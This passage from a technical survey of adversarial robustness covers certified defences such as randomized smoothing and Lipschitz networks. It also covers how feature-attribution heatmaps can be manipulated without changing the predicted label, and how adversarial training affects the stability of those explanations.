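Their main version also removes the noise in one step instead of many. One-step results are blurry but more faithful than those of the usual multi-step process, which tends to add false details. The fresh noise added at each step seems to be the main cause, because a multi-step sampler without it did better still. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 1.0, it raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%.

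The table gives certified accuracies from the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, with the best noise level for each L2 radius:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise | 61.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed model | 67.4% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
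| Diffusion denoiser | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% | – | – | – |

Denoising works best at small radii. At large radii the noise is too strong for the denoiser to recover the image reliably, and at a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet denoising falls behind adversarial training. Denoising also had a data advantage, because its classifiers were trained on larger collections of images. But a fine-tuned network trained only on CIFAR-10 still reached 63.8% at a radius of 0.5, so the additional data explain little of the gain over earlier methods at that radius. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after the denoising and reports better results than eight earlier methods.

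Certified robustness is lower than the robustness of adversarially trained models measured under attack. For CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5, the 20 models on RobustBench average 76.4% accuracy under attack, compared with a certified accuracy of 65.5%. The 76.4% is an upper estimate, so the real gap may be smaller. The gap is much larger in L∞. An L2 radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an L∞ radius of 4.6/255, where the best certified accuracy in the comparison is about 40%. The leading adversarially trained network reaches 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the larger budget of 8/255.

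### Cheaper certificates

Several papers from 2026 try to avoid the thousands of network runs, but each gives a weaker guarantee or relies on an approximation. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then uses a separate set of images to convert the predictions into radii that hold with high probability.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, treat most of the network as linear around the image. Gaussian noise in the input then produces approximately Gaussian scores, so they can sample from a simple distribution over the classes without running the network again. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4 and offer a theoretical justification for the certificate. But their radii deserve less trust than Cohen's, because the confidence bound covers the error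 from sampling the approximation and not the error of the approximation itself. The linear formula is accurate for small changes, but smoothing noise is not small. With σ = 0.25, its typical length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 14.

Zargarbashi and colleagues are more explicit about what they give up. Their method adds noise to the image once and approves the prediction if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. Only images that fail the full certificate can be approved by mistake, so they choose a threshold that such images rarely pass, allowing for what an attacker could do. This guarantees that on average at most 5% of future inputs will be approved after an attack has changed their predicted label.

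With the ImageNet network above, the quick check had 48.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing. At a radius of 0.5, the figures were 28.0% and 47.6%. The quick check needed 51 network runs per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those were used to choose the label. The 5% is an average over all inputs, so the errors may be concentrated in one class, and an attacker can look for images of that class. The method seems suitable for screening large numbers of images, but not for a system in which every answer matters.

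### Votes that discard some copies

Some systems use another shortcut that breaks the proof: they discard noisy copies that look implausible or on which the network is unsure, and count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) explains why the usual formula then fails. Suppose a system discards 90% of the copies and the network labels 90% of the remaining ones "cat". Putting p_A = 0.9 into the formula is wrong, because only 9% of all the copies were both kept and labelled "cat". The proof limits how much this 9% can change when an attacker alters the image, but the share of copies kept can also change.

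They give an example with a single number as input and σ = 1. The system keeps a noisy copy only if it is below −1, where the label is "cat", or above 1, where it is "dog". For an input of −0.1, 57.6% of the surviving copies are labelled "cat", and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the answer changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

The remedy is to count discarded copies in the total. At −0.1, 18.4% of all copies are kept and classified as "cat", and 13.6% are kept and classified as "dog". The formula then gives ½ × (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, the exact distance to the boundary. This correction requires no additional network runs and doesn't change the classifier's answers. Khilji and colleagues proved that the usual formula remains valid without this correction if the kept region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. But in a published system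 that filters by confidence, they found labels that changed inside the radius that the usual formula would give.

### Certificates without sampling

Deterministic methods prove stability from the network's weights, with no noise and no error rate. Exact solvers search for any harmful change within the budget, but as of 2019 they could handle only networks of up to moderate size. A more scalable approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant K, the most its output can change per unit change in the input. If the sign of a single score determines the label, a score of s can't change sign within an L2 distance of |s|/K. The constants of successive layers multiply, so the bound is useless unless each layer's constant is close to 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network mostly from rotations, reflections and shifts, which preserve distances exactly, and scales it to two billion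 weights. Certifying a prediction takes a single run of the network. On CIFAR-10, with additional synthetic images for training, it certifies 55.8% of test images at a radius of 0.42, while smoothing with a diffusion denoiser reaches 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, it certifies 22.4%, a record for this kind of method, but smoothing reaches 54.3%.

It is easy to overlook that the Lipschitz constants of successive blocks multiply. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine limited Lipschitz constants with random noise inside the network and report 55.6% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. They argue that each block of the network at most doubles distances, and state that the same limit holds for a stack of such blocks. But two such blocks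 in a row can increase distances fourfold. Unless something else in the network keeps the overall constant low, the certified radii are too large.

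## Why can an explanation change when the prediction does not?

The defences described so far try to keep a model's label from changing. A feature attribution, however, usually depends on how steeply the model's score rises or falls around the input. This slope can change completely while the score stays almost the same, so an attacker can alter the heatmap meant to explain the label without changing the label itself.

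### How attribution methods score a feature

For an image classifier, the features are the pixels, and the output f that an attribution explains is usually the score of the predicted class before the network converts it into a probability.

The plain gradient method uses the slopes ∇f(x) as the attribution, so a pixel ranks high if a slight change to it would change the score a lot. This takes only one backward pass, but it can miss pixels that matter. Suppose the score rises with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and is flat above that. At a brightness of 0.8 the slope is zero, so the pixel's attribution is zero, although turning it black would lower the score.

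Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the slopes along a straight line from a baseline u, often a black image, to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − uᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (u + α(x − u)) dα

The average now includes the slopes at brightness levels below 0.5, so the pixel gets a nonzero attribution. The attributions of all the features add up to f(x) − f(u), the image's score minus the baseline's.

LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as the attribution. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. It averages how much the output changes when a feature is added to different sets of other features. Reference values usually replace the missing features.

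These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that each method's definition of importance depends on its own assumptions, such as the choice of baseline. Researchers therefore have no agreed correct map to check explanations against, which is one reason they test whether a method at least gives similar explanations for nearly identical inputs.

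### Measuring stability

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, measure this with a local Lipschitz ratio. Writing e(x) for the explanation of x, it is

max over x′ near x of ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖₂ / ‖x′ − x‖₂.

A large ratio means some tiny change to the input produces a large change in the explanation. The ratio depends on the scale of the class scores. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by ten changes none of the labels but makes the gradients, and therefore the ratio, ten times larger.

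Overlap of the top-ranked features, meaning the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that are still among the top k after the change, avoids the problem of scale. It can be too strict, since a finely speckled map that shifts by one pixel may look the same to a person but have almost no overlap with the original. The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes closer to what people see because it compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps region by region, with a score of 1 for identical maps.

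The fourth measure, relative output stability (ROS), comes from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. It compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's class scores h:

ROS = max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, c)

The maximum covers nearby inputs with the same predicted label, the division by e(x) is done feature by feature, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher ROS means a less stable explanation. A pixel whose original attribution was close to zero can dominate the numerator. Also, because the numerator uses relative changes and the denominator uses absolute ones, multiplying all the class scores by ten makes ROS up to ten times smaller. Comparisons of ROS between different networks therefore need care.

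### Stability and faithfulness

An explanation should be faithful as well as stable, meaning that it should reflect what the model uses to make its prediction. A method that returns the same map for every image is perfectly stable, but the map does not show why the model labelled one picture "cat" and another "dog". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test faithfulness by removing features and checking whether the predicted probability falls most for those with the highest attributions. In an image, removing a pixel means replacing it with another value, such as black, and the replacement itself may also affect the prediction.

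An explanation can be both stable and faithful. For a linear classifier w·x + b, the gradient is w for every input, so it is constant and describes the model exactly. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that forcing the Lipschitz ratio down can make an explanation insensitive even to small input changes that alter the prediction. They recommend making explanations as stable as faithfulness allows.

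### A steady output with an unsteady gradient

A model with two inputs shows how the slope and the output come apart:

f(x) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000 x₂)

The second term can never add or subtract more than 0.01, so the output hardly depends on x₂. But the slope along x₂ is 10 cos(1000 x₂), which swings between 10 and −10. Let x₁ be 0.5 and use a baseline of zero for Integrated Gradients:

| x₂ | Output | Gradient | x₂'s share of the absolute gradient | Integrated Gradients |
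|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | (1, 10) | 91% | (0.5, 0) |
| π/2000 | 0.51 | (1, 0) | 0% | (0.5, 0.01) |
| π/1000 | 0.50 | (1, −10) | 91% | (0.5, 0) |

Moving x₂ from 0 to π/1000 (about 0.003) reverses the sign of the larger slope but leaves the output exactly the same. This move is smaller than one grey level, which is 1/255 (about 0.004). Many saliency maps show absolute values, so they would not show the reversal. Half the move would change even these maps, because x₂ would go from being the most important feature to having no influence.

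For the full move, the Lipschitz ratio is 20/0.00314, or about 6,400. ROS is 2/c, because the gradient changes by 200% in one feature while the output does not change. ROS therefore depends entirely on the constant c, which is a drawback when the attacker is trying to keep the output fixed.

The general rule is that, to first order, a small change δ to the input changes the gradient by

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ,

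where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change. In the example, the second derivative along x₂ is −10,000 sin(1000 x₂). At x₂ = 0 this is zero, so the approximation misses the change completely. Using the average of H along the path makes the formula exact. The average is about −6,366, and multiplying it by π/1000 gives −20, the full change from 10 to −10.

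Limiting how much the output can change doesn't limit H. A ripple A sin(k x₂) moves the output by at most A, but its slope reaches A × k and its second derivative reaches A × k². With A = 0.0001 and k = 100,000, the ripple moves the output a hundred times less than before, but the gradient still swings between 10 and −10. A model can therefore have robust predictions, even certified ones, and still give unstable explanations.

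A network built from ReLUs consists of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border to the next, while the output stays continuous. A very small change to an input near a border can therefore change its explanation.

Integrated Gradients did well in the table because averaging cancels the ripple, but adding a third input can make it unstable. Let f(x) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000(x₂ − x₃)), with all three inputs at 0.5 and a baseline of zero. On the line from the baseline to this input, x₂ and x₃ are always equal, so the sine stays at its steepest point and the attribution is (0.5, 5, −5). Raising x₂ by π/1000 makes the sine's slope average to zero along the new line, which changes the attribution to (0.5, 0, 0) while the output stays at 0.5.

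### Attacking the explanation of a real network

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, showed that explanations of real image classifiers are just as easy to change. Their attack resembles PGD, but raises the difference between the old and new saliency maps instead of the loss:

1. Choose a measure of difference. One version of the attack lowers the attributions of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
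2. Take 300 small steps that increase this measure, keeping every colour value within ε of the original.
3. Among the images produced along the way, return the one whose map differs most and whose predicted label is unchanged.

The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the attack with a smooth approximation in place of the ReLUs, then tested the resulting images on the original network.

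The experiments used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. They compared the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards from the output layer by layer. Randomly moving every value up or down by 8 of the 255 colour steps left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels in the top 1,000, whichever method was used. Targeted attacks changed the maps far more, and did so significantly even when values could move by only 2 steps. Integrated Gradients was the most stable method against both noise and attacks.

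Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mostly reshuffled individual pixels. How far the centre of mass moved matched their visual impression better than overlap did, and only the targeted attacks moved it far. Noise is therefore unlikely to mislead a user who looks at the general region of a heatmap, but a targeted attack can mislead them badly.

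Explanations that don't use heatmaps are vulnerable too. Influence functions explain a prediction by identifying the training images that affected it most. After a targeted change of 8 colour steps to each of 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the original five most influential training images remained in the top five. In one case, the network became more confident in its correct label, sunflower, but the training images given as the explanation changed from yellow flowers to pink and red roses.

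To find out why the label stays the same, Ghorbani and colleagues compared two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images: the one that changes the score fastest and the one that changes the gradient fastest. The angle between them was generally close to 90 degrees, as would be expected by chance, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly always within about three degrees of a right angle. Even so, an attacker needs only this near-right angle. If H stretches changes along the second direction by a factor λ, a step of length s changes the gradient by λs and the score by only about λs²/2, so halving the step halves the effect on the explanation but quarters the effect on the score.

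### Choosing what the explanation shows

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. In one case they altered a photograph so that its heatmap spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated". Their method adjusts the image x′ by gradient descent to minimise

‖e(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

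where t is the target map, g(x) is the network's list of outputs, and γ sets how strictly the outputs must stay the same.

The experiment tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, a standard network, using 100 randomly selected ImageNet photographs for each method. The methods included the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backwards through the layers. The aim was to alter each photograph so that its heatmap matched a target, the heatmap of a second random photograph. A picture of a dog, for instance, might get the heatmap of a picture of a cat. For all six methods, the new heatmaps closely resembled their targets, and the altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals. No predicted label changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

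Recent vision-language models have the same weakness. CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, labels an image by comparing a summary of the whole picture with each candidate description. A common heatmap for CLIP compares the description with each patch of the picture. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, changed the patches' values while holding the summary's label fixed. On ImageNet, no candidate's probability moved by more than 0.004, but the overlap between the top-ranked patches before and after the attack was only 0.45 to 0.55, depending on the version of CLIP. Overlap is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either, so about 62% to 71% of the top patches stayed in the top set. The attack was much weaker on Flickr30k, a second photo dataset, where the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87. The attack limits how many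 pixels change, not how much each one changes, so these results aren't comparable with attacks at a fixed L∞ budget.

### Curvature sets the limit

Dombrowski and colleagues also worked out how far such manipulation can go. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is at right angles to it. An attacker who keeps the output fixed moves along this surface, so the direction of the gradient can change quickly only where the surface bends sharply. Writing n for the gradient scaled to length 1, they proved that for two inputs p and q on the surface

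‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| × d(p, q) ≤ β × C × d(p, q).

Here λ_max is the greatest curvature in the area, d is the distance along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem requires a network that uses softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and β sets how closely softplus follows the ReLU's kink. As β grows, the kink returns and the right-hand side grows without bound, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an ordinary ReLU network. A smaller β makes the network smoother and its gradients provably steadier.

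In the two-input example, the surface is a wavy line with a curvature of up to 10,000. The points at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = π/1000 are 0.003 apart in a straight line but about 0.020 apart along the wave. The bound is therefore about 200, although two arrows of length 1 cannot differ by more than 2. So the theorem guarantees stability where a network is nearly flat, but a large bound doesn't prove that an explanation is unstable.

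Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a similar limit for a model with a single neuron, H(w·x), where H is now the neuron's activation function. The plain gradient changes by at most

(largest |H″|) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖.

This also grows with curvature, but a single neuron can't show how a heatmap moves because its gradient is always a multiple of w. Changing the input scales every attribution by the same factor, so their ranking by absolute size stays the same. The highlighted region can shift only if the model combines several neurons with different weights and the input change affects some of them more than others.

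### Is the explanation at fault, or the model?

Sometimes the explanation changes because the model works differently on the altered input. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with a small network that separates two rings of points. Some slightly moved points kept their predicted label, but the network's internal representations of them were far from those of the original points and resembled those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should change in such a case. If a network recognises a cat by its ears in one picture and by its tail in an almost identical one, a faithful heatmap must highlight the ears in the first and the tail in the second.

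In other cases the explanation method adds instability. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to a handwritten digit, the predicted probability changed by no more than 0.0001, but the explanations from several standard methods changed visibly. LIME and SHAP were particularly unstable, even where the model was stable. Part of this may be sampling error, since each explanation was based on only 100 altered copies of the input. Running LIME twice on the same input is a simple check, because any difference in the results comes from the method. The CLIP heatmap has a different fault. It uses the values of separate patches, while the label depends on the summary of the whole picture, so an attacker can change the heatmap and keep the label the same.

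Whether the plain gradient is faithful depends on what the reader wants to know. In the two-input example, it correctly describes the effect of a tiny change at every point, because the slope along x₂ is 10 at one place and −10 at the other. But most people who look at a heatmap want to know which feature produced the output, and for that the gradient is misleading, because x₂ contributes at most 0.01 and x₁ contributes 0.5.

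Removing the newly highlighted pixels can help to tell the cases apart. If the score falls sharply, the model has probably come to rely on them, and if it hardly changes, the new heatmap is probably wrong. Averaging over nearby inputs can steady a noisy method, but if the model itself is erratic, a steadier heatmap would only hide this. In that case, getting explanations that are both stable and faithful requires making the model smoother, for example by trying adversarial training.

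## Does adversarial training make explanations more stable?

Adversarial training usually gives a network clearer heatmaps that change less under random noise. It doesn't guarantee that the heatmaps will stay stable under attack, because it limits how far the loss can rise but doesn't directly limit how fast the gradients can change. Researchers have proved that robust predictions and stable explanations go together in very simple models, but a deep network can have one without the other.

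### Where the two goals coincide

For a linear classifier, adversarial training makes both predictions and explanations more stable. Let the score be w·x + b. Integrated Gradients gives feature i the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ), where u is the baseline, so moving that feature by δᵢ changes its attribution by wᵢδᵢ. If every feature can move by up to ε, the sizes of these changes add up to at most ε‖w‖₁, which is also the most an attacker can lower the score. In the cat-and-dog example with 3,072 weights, both maximums are 0.96 at ε = 8/255, and adversarial training reduces both.

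Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, proved a related result for single-layer networks with the usual losses. They showed that adding a penalty for unstable explanations to the ordinary loss gives the loss in Mądry's min-max objective. For each nearby image, Integrated Gradients divides the change in loss among the features, and the penalty is the largest sum of absolute attributions that any permitted change to the image can produce. The two losses are equal because the worst attack on such a model moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so all the attributions are positive and add up to the total increase in loss.

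This equality can fail in a deep network because some features can raise the loss while others lower it. The linear case is also easy, because a linear model's plain gradient can't change even without adversarial training.

### Why the maps become sparse

A sparse map concentrates the attribution on a few pixels. In a linear model, L∞ adversarial training sets the weights of weakly informative pixels to zero, so those pixels get zero attribution. Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training also makes the maps of deep networks sparser. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all attributions have the same size and close to 1 if a single pixel has nearly all the attribution.

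On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini index of Integrated Gradients by 0.081 and lowered clean accuracy by 0.57%. An L1 penalty on the weights, a standard way to make them sparse, raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51%. With logistic regression on a spam dataset, the two methods raised the index by similar amounts (0.17 and 0.15). Sparse weights therefore seem to explain sparse maps in single-layer models but not in deep networks.

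Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, look at the gradient instead of the weights. To first order, an attacker who can move every pixel by ε can change a score f by ε‖∇f‖₁, so training against this attacker favours gradients with a small L1 norm.

Keeping the L1 norm of the gradient small favours sparsity because relying on a weak clue adds more to the norm than relying on a strong one for the same change in score. Suppose cats and dogs differ on average by 0.2 at one pixel and by 0.1 at another, and the score has to rise by 1 between a typical dog and a typical cat. The gradients (5, 0) and (4, 2) both achieve this, with L1 norms of 5 and 6. An L∞ attacker can therefore change the score less if the model ignores the weaker pixel. Against an L2 attacker, the gradient's Euclidean length matters instead, and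 (4, 2) is the better choice, with a length of 4.47 compared with 5.

Lunk and colleagues proved a general version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes. As the training set and the network grow and the budget shrinks towards zero, the best networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among all such classifiers, this one has the smallest sum of the average L1 norm of its gradient and a measure of its complexity. The theorem covers a training objective that resembles TRADES and matches Mądry's only for particular losses.

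Their experiments suggest that the effect extends further. ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with small budgets were about as accurate as an ordinarily trained network, but their gradients were sparser and had a much lower L1 norm. Adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet showed the same pattern. Training with an L2 budget did not increase sparsity, which is consistent with the two-pixel example.

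### A clear map can still move

A sparse explanation can still be unstable. One example is the function f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), which a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs can compute exactly for positive inputs. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (0.501, 0.500) and (0, 1) at (0.500, 0.501). Both gradients are as sparse as possible, and both have an L1 norm of 1. Between the two points, all the attribution moves from one pixel to the other, although each pixel changes by less than one grey level and the output stays at 0.501.

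The gradients of robust networks also tend to resemble the picture itself, which Tsipras and colleagues had called an unexpected benefit of robustness. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured this resemblance as

alignment = |x · ∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖,

which is the length of the image multiplied by the cosine of the angle between image and gradient (ignoring its sign). For a linear classifier with score w·x and no constant term, the gradient is w, and the formula gives |w·x|/‖w‖, which is exactly the L2 distance from the image to the decision boundary. A more robust linear classifier must therefore have a gradient that looks more like the image.

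In a deep ReLU network, the score is x · ∇f(x) plus a contribution from the constants added in each layer, and this contribution weakens the link between robustness and alignment. Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness by penalising the size of the loss gradient, without using adversarial examples. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. The link held on average, but not for every image.

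Alignment between a heatmap and the image doesn't ensure stability either. Two heatmaps can each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the same image and still be at right angles to each other. For example, one might trace a cat's ears and the other its tail.

### Measuring stability directly

Bhusal and colleagues compared three versions of the same networks: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one that combines adversarial training with an extra smoothing step. They averaged each measure over 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly. The datasets were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and Imagenette. A higher Gini index means a sparser map, and a higher ROS (relative output stability) means a less stable one:

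| Data and explanation | Gini, ordinary | Gini, adversarial | Gini, with smoothing | ROS, ordinary | ROS, adversarial | ROS, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
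| Imagenette, gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Imagenette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made every map sparser and every ROS score worse, but it made the maps more stable as measured by structural similarity. When Bhusal and colleagues added Gaussian noise that left the prediction unchanged, the maps before and after were more similar for the adversarially trained networks on all three datasets.

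The two results are compatible because ROS divides the change in the explanation by the change in the class scores. Suppose a small change to the image gives an ordinary network a relative change in explanation of 1 and a change in scores of 0.5, so its ROS is 2. If the same change gives a robust network a relative change in explanation of 0.5 and a change in scores of 0.2, its ROS is 2.5. The robust network's explanation is twice as stable, but its ROS is worse because its scores are 2.5 times as stable. Sparsity can also raise ROS, which is sensitive to pixels with attributions close to zero.

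The rise in ROS therefore shows that the heatmaps move more for each unit of change in the scores, not that they move more overall. This is a weaker finding than Bhusal and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training can make explanations less stable. The better similarity scores are also limited evidence, because they come from tests with random noise and not from attacks on the explanation.

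The maps also remained about as faithful as before. In a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels and records how quickly accuracy falls, adversarial training raised the CIFAR-10 score from 0.20 to 0.23 for the gradient and from 0.42 to 0.49 for Integrated Gradients. On Fashion-MNIST both scores fell by 0.01.

The training budgets make these results hard to compare with others. For CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST the budget was 0.1, or about 25/255, roughly three times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network still had 80.5% clean accuracy and 54.3% accuracy under PGD. That would be surprising at such a large budget, since the small network tested earlier kept only 22.29% at 16/255. The effective budget was probably smaller than stated, or the attack was weak.

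For Imagenette the budget was only 1/255, with attack steps of 2/255, so each step spanned the whole permitted range. Clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, and accuracy under PGD was only 12.2%. Sitawarin and colleagues' PGD-trained network did better on both measures at a budget of 16/255. The Imagenette results are therefore weak evidence of what well-executed adversarial training does to explanations.

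### Smoothing the network's internal maps

Bhusal and colleagues tried to improve ROS by blurring the network's internal feature maps. Their block comes after the first group of layers. It applies a 3 by 3 Gaussian blur to each feature map, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the originals:

output = A + mix(blur(A)).

On Fashion-MNIST, this undid about two thirds of the rise in the gradient's ROS. On CIFAR-10, it lowered ROS only from 2.55 to 2.54, still above the ordinary network's 2.33. (For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper gives both 4.36 and 4.16, and only the second would be lower than with ordinary training.) Placing the block later in the network worked slightly worse. The effect may be small partly because the block adds the original maps back in, so their fine detail can still reach the later layers.

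Other filters gave uneven results. A mean filter lowered the gradient's ROS to 2.52 on Imagenette, better than ordinary training, but raised it to 2.59 on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter gave the best ROS for the gradient (10.01) but the worst for Integrated Gradients (11.94).

People did prefer the smoothed maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 without knowing which network had produced it, and at the end chose the most comprehensible of three maps side by side:

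| Training | Gives enough information | Makes me trust the classification | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Most of the gain in trust came from adversarial training, and smoothing added only 0.06. Some students described the adversarially trained maps as sharp but incomplete. The study didn't show participants how a map changes when its image changes slightly, so the ratings reflect how the maps look, not how stable they are, and people may well trust a sharp map that an attacker could easily change.

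### Changing one kind of robustness without the other

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tested explanations against an attack that makes one image's heatmap resemble another's, like that of Dombrowski and colleagues. They measured the squared distance between the two heatmaps before and after the attack, and counted a large distance afterwards as robustness. They used 22,350 pairs drawn from 150 CIFAR-10 images.

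They first trained a small convolutional network with TRADES and increased the weight on stable predictions. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 34.87%, but the explanations became hardly any harder to manipulate. The distance left after the attack almost doubled, from 6.2 to 11.6 (in units of 10⁻⁷), but the distance before the attack had also risen, from 10.4 to 18.6. The attacker closed 40% of the gap in the first case and 38% in the last, so the larger final distance is not strong evidence of a link between the two kinds of robustness.

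Sparsity probably explains much of the larger starting distance. If two heatmaps each divide a total attribution of 1 equally among k pixels and share no pixels, the squared distance between them is 2/k, which is 0.002 for 1,000 pixels and 0.2 for ten. Sparse maps of different images therefore start further apart than dense ones, even if they are just as easy to change.

Robust classifiers also tend to have a flat loss landscape, meaning the classification loss changes little around each image. Chen, Huang and colleagues tested whether explanations are similarly stable. They added increasing amounts of random noise to an image and recorded the distance from its heatmap to the target. The curves for the different TRADES networks lay at different heights, but none was noticeably flatter than the others.

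They then tried to change the explanations on purpose. Their method, SEP, adds one term to the adversarial training loss:

λ × ‖e(x + ζ) − e(x)‖²,

where e is the explanation and ζ is random noise. A positive λ penalises explanations that change under noise, and a negative λ rewards them. With the same small network on CIFAR-10, and distances again in units of 10⁻⁷, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Share of gap closed |
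|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.08% | 0.00% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| Adversarial | 64.85% | 35.11% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 59% |
| Adversarial, change penalised | 64.94% | 35.25% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64% |
| Adversarial, change rewarded | 64.56% | 34.86% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 60% |

The last three networks resist attacks on the label equally well, but the distances between their heatmaps differ more than fivefold. Second derivatives confirmed the difference, with a much flatter explanation landscape when training penalised change and a sharper one when training rewarded it.

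Chen, Huang and colleagues also conclude that flattening the landscape makes explanations less robust, because it leaves the heatmap closer to the attacker's target. This conclusion depends on using that distance to measure robustness. A network that gave the same heatmap for every image would have a distance of zero and count as completely unprotected, although no attacker could change its heatmap. The paper is also inconsistent, since its closing section describes the same flattening as an improvement.

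The share of the gap closed is a fairer comparison, and on this measure the results for adversarial training itself are mixed. The share rose from 40% to 59% in the small network but fell from 56% to 32% in a ResNet-18. The Fashion-MNIST results are less trustworthy because one adversarially trained network was more accurate under attack (73.98%) than on clean inputs (62.85%), so something was wrong with the attack or the test.

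### The height of a ripple and its slope

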